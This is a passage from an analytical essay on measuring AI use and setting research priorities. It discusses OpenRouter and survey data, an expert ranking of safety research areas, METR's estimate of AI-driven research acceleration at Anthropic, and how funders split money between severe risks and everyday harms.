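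Aubakirova and colleagues did not see the text of any request. Their categories come from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of requests, from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier uses at most the first 1,000 characters (roughly 250 tokens), which in a typical agent's prompt may contain only standing instructions.

OpenRouter's data also miss large parts of the market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that they exclude big companies with negotiated contracts and developers' own consumer products. They also exclude models that people run on their own machines. Small models are the most likely to be run that way, so their declining share on OpenRouter may not reflect a decline in use. All of the study's authors work for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenRouter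 benefits if readers think its traffic represents the market.

### People who don't use AI, and poorer countries

Surveys can reach people who don't use AI, but until recently they asked little about the work those people do. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which of these they did and which they used AI for. They collected almost 14,000 responses from employed Americans between August 2025 and May 2026.

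People doing the same work differed widely in how much they used AI. The task a worker was doing explained about 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44%, and age, sex, race and education explained little of the increase. Some people use AI for nearly everything and others for almost nothing. Only 8% of receptionists used AI, although their exposure score predicted 54%.

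Practice may be part of the explanation. Among current users, those who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks, out of an average of 4.7 that workers performed. Skills, beliefs and employers' rules could matter as much, but the survey doesn't measure them. AI companies' surveys don't help here; for example, the respondents in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) were all Claude users.

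In poorer countries, even basic data on use are scarce. A donation scheme has collected complete ChatGPT histories in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses histories from 1,057 people, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in the same four countries. Both papers are about privacy, but researchers could also use such a collection to study what people there use AI for. They would still learn little about farmers or market traders, because the donors came from Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks.

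The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI, covers far more countries but asks for opinions. It updates its Global Pulse indicators every two months. They cover how AI is spreading, how much people trust it, and whether they think it is worth the risks (Jackson, *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*). The questions include whether people's employers expect them to use AI and whether AI agents act for them without oversight.

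In the first published results, respondents trusted only family doctors more than AI chatbots. They trusted chatbots more than they trusted faith leaders, civil servants, elected representatives or the companies that build chatbots. No more than a quarter of respondents strongly supported any technology on the list, which ranged from messaging apps to artificial general intelligence. Even people who thought they would probably lose their job expected AI to improve the cost of living and their free time. AI for Humanity's newsletter, *Sigmund Droid*, reports that 58% of respondents to Global Dialogues, the project's wider survey, trust AI chatbots.

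That survey reaches thousands of people in more than 70 countries. If the total were 5,000, that would be an average of about 70 per country, and a national result of 50% would have a margin of error of 12 points even with random samples. The Pulse is therefore better suited to tracking worldwide trends than to comparing countries such as Kenya and Ghana.

One of its questions, whether respondents know somebody who has lost a job to automation, is also easy to misread. If one person in 1,000 has lost a job this way and everybody knows 300 people, about 26% of respondents will say yes. A rise in that percentage would be a useful warning, but the percentage isn't a rate of job loss.

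### Comparing one company's figures with another's

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with task data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They left out Google because it hasn't published figures for individual tasks. The correlation between the shares of use that OpenAI and Anthropic assign to each task is 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between Anthropic and Microsoft it is 0.08.

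The companies agree fairly well about which tasks are common, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.69 when only the task rankings are compared. Most of the disagreement comes from a few very large categories. OpenAI's classifier puts more than 15% of messages under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. When a lawyer edits a contract, O\*NET would count it as preparing a legal document, but the classifier labels it only as editing.

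Even perfect labels wouldn't show which tasks people have adopted AI for. As Bick and colleagues set out, the number of chats about a task is

C = ω × a × n,

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of that work for which people use AI, and n is the number of chats it takes each time. Suppose bookkeeping is 10% of work, people use AI for a tenth of it, and each job takes six messages. Legal research is 2% of work, people use AI for half of it, and each job takes three messages. Bookkeeping then produces twice as many messages, although lawyers are five times as likely to use AI for their task.

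Survey data on ω and a could correct for this, and Google could make its figures comparable by publishing them task by task. But even with the common categories in the workforce data bill, the companies would have to use a classifier to guess whether someone editing a contract is a lawyer, unless they start asking users their occupations.

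## Where researchers agree and disagree on priorities

Companies, statisticians and academics would still have to decide which questions to study first even if they combined all their records. Most agendas include reasons for their priorities but no comparison with the alternatives. Larger groups gave their views on what matters most in two recent exercises, one using a questionnaire and the other discussion groups.

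### A ranking by 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the fields they knew. For each area in those fields, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (importance), and how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). An area's "promise" score is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

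Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25.

Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth, with

4.67 × 4.22 ≈ 19.7.

Only three people rated the importance of forecasting, the top area, and four rated its tractability. Nine people rated agent oversight on both. If one of the three had given forecasting a 3 for importance instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The same change by one of the nine would have lowered agent oversight's score to 18.8 and moved it from fourth place to fifth. The order near the top therefore depends heavily on who replied, and O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional.

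Multiplying the scores also lowers the ranking of problems that are important but expensive. Controlling access to the files that contain a model was joint third for importance (4.75), but it came 44th overall because few raters thought $10 million would achieve much (2.75). For a government with $200 million to spend, the importance scores are a better starting point than the overall ranking.

O'Brien and colleagues also calculated how much the raters differed. The table shows the variance in ratings, averaged over importance and tractability, for the areas they list as having the most and least agreement.

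| Most agreement | Variance | Least agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 0.29 | AI designs that allow proofs of safety | 2.80 |
| Security where many agents interact | 0.34 | Tracing features and circuits inside models | 2.56 |
| Checking methods for interpreting models | 0.44 | Data centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
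| Oversight of AI agents | 0.47 | Tamper-proof hardware | 1.95 |

Raters mostly agreed on the value of finding and measuring problems, but disagreed about how to build AI without them. The 12 ratings of provably safe designs varied more than ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 would (a variance of about 2), so some raters must have been very enthusiastic and others dismissive. However, raters scored only the fields they had chosen, so the agreement on evaluation is partly evaluation researchers agreeing that their own work is useful.

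The definition of severe harm, more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, also affected the result. That wording suggests disasters, although a mild harm could qualify in principle if it affected enough people. For example, bad AI advice that cost 50 million people $300 each would add up to $15 billion. But loneliness and a decline in people's judgement have no obvious dollar value.

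O'Brien and colleagues also left out governance and sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions around it. They then dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The 29 also included tests of whether AI can do AI research, which are now the subject of a fierce dispute. The ranked area closest to studying use was human-AI interaction, which came 57th out of 76 based on four or five ratings. This is weak evidence that experts consider use unimportant, because most of the ways to study it weren't on the list.

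### Questions from a broader group

In September 2025, RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, and Elon University brought together nearly 500 people online and in person, including researchers, university leaders and people from industry. Southwell, Rainie and colleagues (2026), in *Human Interactions with Artificial Intelligences*, describe how 178 of them split into 23 discussion groups on education and work, health, creativity, or governance. Each group had to name the most important questions about the role of humans as AI develops, with no severity threshold or budget.

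Four teams then used AI tools to turn the same set of notes into research questions. The health questions show how much the teams' questions depended on the method.

| How the team worked | One of its questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Two AI tools summarised the notes while a person read them all | How can AI balance efficiency with humane care? |
| GPT-5 scored every question on seven criteria | Which ways of prompting AI best reduce bias in health research? |
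| The team and ChatGPT developed claims to test | Do AI scheduling tools change how many patients complete a referral? |
| One analyst questioned Claude about the notes | What rules would establish who is accountable when AI harms a patient? |

The question about referrals is the easiest to study, because a researcher could compare health centres that have the tool with similar ones that don't. Accountability is mainly a matter for lawmakers, though evidence could inform them. It is also hard to tell how much of each question came from the participants and how much from the software. The creativity questions have especially little evidence behind them, because the analyst who filtered the notes for that topic found responses from only four groups.

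Some concerns came up under every topic, including fair access to AI, transparency and human oversight. Fairness and accountability are among the fields that received too few ratings to appear in O'Brien's ranking. The two studies asked different questions, so their results don't establish that technical experts and everyone else want different things. Southwell and colleagues asked about the role of humans, so participants were unlikely to suggest tests for biological weapons, while O'Brien and colleagues limited the answers to technical work by asking about technical fixes for disasters.

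A fairer comparison would ask each person in both groups to divide $100 million among the items on the same list, which would include dangerous-capability tests and studies of schools and clinics. Any remaining differences would reflect what people value or expect rather than what the organisers asked.

### Severe risks or everyday harms

The UK's AI Security Institute prioritizes severe harms, as does Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in its AI governance funding. Coefficient Giving's call for governance projects, which closed in January 2026, excluded work unlikely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risks. Others want to start with AI's effects on ordinary life. In Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a coalition from research, industry, philanthropy and civil society calls for large, coordinated investment in the human and institutional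 side of AI. Microsoft's *Societal AI* sets out a research agenda on questions such as fairness, human values and regulation.

The best argument for putting severe risks first is that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a certain but modest one. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, the same as from a harm that is certain to cost each of 50 million people $200 a year. Society can also correct a bad chatbot, but it may be unable to recover from such an attack and learn from it.

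People on the other side can reply that the 0.1% is a guess. If the true figure is 0.001%, the expected loss falls to $100 million, and nobody has the data to say which is right, whereas a survey can check the $200. This is a good objection to confident rankings, but it is also a reason to study severe risks. Research that showed whether the chance was nearer 0.1% or 0.001% would be hard to find, but it would be worth far more than research that refined $200 to $210.

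The two camps also overlap more than their agendas suggest. Coefficient Giving has a separate programme on health and incomes in poorer countries, so the dispute within that organisation is over how much each programme gets. The dispute across the field is probably also over how to divide resources, since few researchers think that either kind of harm deserves no study.

### Testing models or studying use

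In slides published by the World Bank, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan concludes that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. AI passed the bar exam years ago, but he points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Researchers who want to evaluate AI in hospitals and offices make the same argument.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This is strong evidence against trusting a developer's own tests. It is weaker evidence for studying how tools are used, because someone could probably have found the fault by running the tool on another hospital's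 records, without observing doctors.

Supporters of model testing can reply that nobody can study how a model is used before its release, and that for some risks it would be reckless to wait. If a model could help one user in a million make a deadly virus, the danger would come from that one person, whom a study of typical users would probably miss. For such risks, it is most useful to know how much the model can help a determined person.

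A classroom tutor does little good if most pupils use it to copy answers, even if the best pupil with the best prompts learns a great deal. Researchers should therefore choose a method according to whether the outcome depends on a few extreme users or on what most people do. By this rule, Open Philanthropy was right to fund tests of hacking skills, but benchmarks were a poor way to find out whether AI would automate office work.

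### Early signals or firm causal evidence

Early signals are available sooner than the results of randomised trials, but they can be explained in several ways. Examples include the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI and the speed of research inside AI companies.

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed results from released and unreleased models, staffing data, computing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures in a forecast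 and puts the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7 times, or 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

This estimate is based on how fast the models improve rather than on counts of agent hours or lines of code, but it is very uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. When that range is converted in the same way, AI's contribution could be a speed-up of anywhere from 1.08 to 2.3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range themselves. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

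The argument for acting on such figures anyway is that firm evidence may come too late. If AI research now moves at twice its old pace, a two-year study covers four years of progress at the old rate. Even early signals reach the public slowly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, and outsiders learned of this nearly four months after that date.

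The case for waiting is that a wrong explanation leads to the wrong remedy. If high interest rates caused most of the fall in junior hiring, a tax on AI would not bring the jobs back. Economists who run trials can also point out that promising early results often shrink when someone adds a control group.

The evidence required for a policy should depend on the cost of being wrong. Suppose preparing a retraining scheme costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if mass layoffs came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of layoffs is above 10%, so a government that already puts the chance at 30% gains nothing by waiting for a study that might raise its estimate to 60%. If the scheme cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and the same study could change the decision. A permanent change to the tax system should rest on much better evidence than a cheap step such as adding occupations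 to wage records, for which an early sign is enough.

### What sets the pace

The deepest disagreement is about whether the pace of change will depend on AI's capabilities or on people and organisations. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces STABL, a new non-profit research organisation. It divides opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. People who see only the potential expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to overcome the obstacles, while those who see only the obstacles tend to treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. STABL aims to do research that takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

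Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other replies that clinical trials take years no matter how fast laboratories find new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this point but think the analysis should start there, by asking how to make trials faster.

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain here, as they do in AI research. If a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test, instant discovery would still leave a seven-year wait, so learning what delays trials could help more than improving the model further.

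The opposing view is that AI research could speed itself up so much that other considerations hardly matter. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers, probably in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest of the group, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

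Whether acceleration compounds depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. In the table, the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. If every further doubling needs the same amount of research, each takes half as long as the last, because research has become twice as fast. If each needs twice as much research as the one before, each still takes 12 months.

| Speed of research | Each doubling equally hard | Each doubling twice as hard as the last |
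|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| From 2 to 4 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| From 4 to 8 times | 3 months | 12 months |
| From 8 to 16 times | 1.5 months | 12 months |
| Total | 22.5 months | 48 months |

A company that has reached double speed can't tell from that alone which column it is in. Nathan Lambert takes a middle position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI helps to improve AI, and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but not a runaway acceleration. He wrote this in March, well before METR published its estimate.

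Narayanan raises a different objection, that doing tasks faster isn't the same as making progress faster. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, he says, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. In science, he adds, true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI does every well-defined task, because they will keep the work that is hard to specify. He thinks this is good because it keeps people in control.

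That last point weakens his case, because if nobody can recognise progress while it happens, no measurement taken now could show he is wrong about the pace. METR's assessment is also some evidence against him, since it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where he would expect AI to do well.

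Both sides accept that AI has advanced fastest on work that is easy to check, but they disagree about whether it will soon manage work that is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues are testing this through CRUX, a series of evaluations on long, messy tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers during 2027, that will remove one of the main reasons to expect a human bottleneck in AI research. If METR returns to Anthropic in a year and still finds research running at about twice its old pace, that will be strong evidence against the view that research speedups compound.

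The two views are also partly about different things. AI research could accelerate as Cotra expects while hospitals, courts and schools change at their usual speed for several more years. Labour statistics would then show little change until AI became far more powerful, and someone who watched only those statistics would get no warning.

### Agreement in words and in spending

Nearly every agenda includes better evaluation as a priority. O'Brien's respondents agreed on it more than on almost anything else. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States, wants valid and transparent evaluations of AI's reliability and social impact in the settings where people use it. Southwell and colleagues call for evidence that compares technologies and covers unintended consequences. Kapoor and colleagues list measurement first on their agenda.

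O'Brien and the Consortium both call for better evaluation, but they mean different things by it. Six of the top ten areas in O'Brien's ranking are about evaluating dangerous capabilities, while the Consortium's version would require research in workplaces and clinics. Because both use the same term, a funder could pay only for laboratory tests and still appear to follow both groups' advice.

Many agendas also call for giving outsiders more access to AI systems or data, and for giving the people AI affects a say. The Consortium goes furthest on the second point and wants affected communities to lead in defining the problems. Several discussion groups at the RTI meeting had similar concerns. At most funders, however, staff still write the list of questions before anyone applies.

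Budgets show priorities better than wording does, because money spent on one study isn't available for another. In its 2023 calls for proposals, Open Philanthropy put far more money into benchmarks than into research on use and impact, although it described both as ways to learn about AI's real-world effects. Initial grants in its later governance programme are typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, all for work related to catastrophic risk. Severe risks don't get most of the money everywhere, though. Anthropic's fund for testing economic remedies is several times as large as Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls combined, although much of that money has only been promised.

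These examples can't be added up into a total for the field because funders use different categories, companies rarely publish what their research teams cost, and a single grant can cover both a benchmark and a study of its users. If the main funders labelled each grant by what it measures (capability, adoption, use or impact), anyone could check within a year or two whether the widespread calls to study AI in the real world had changed funding.
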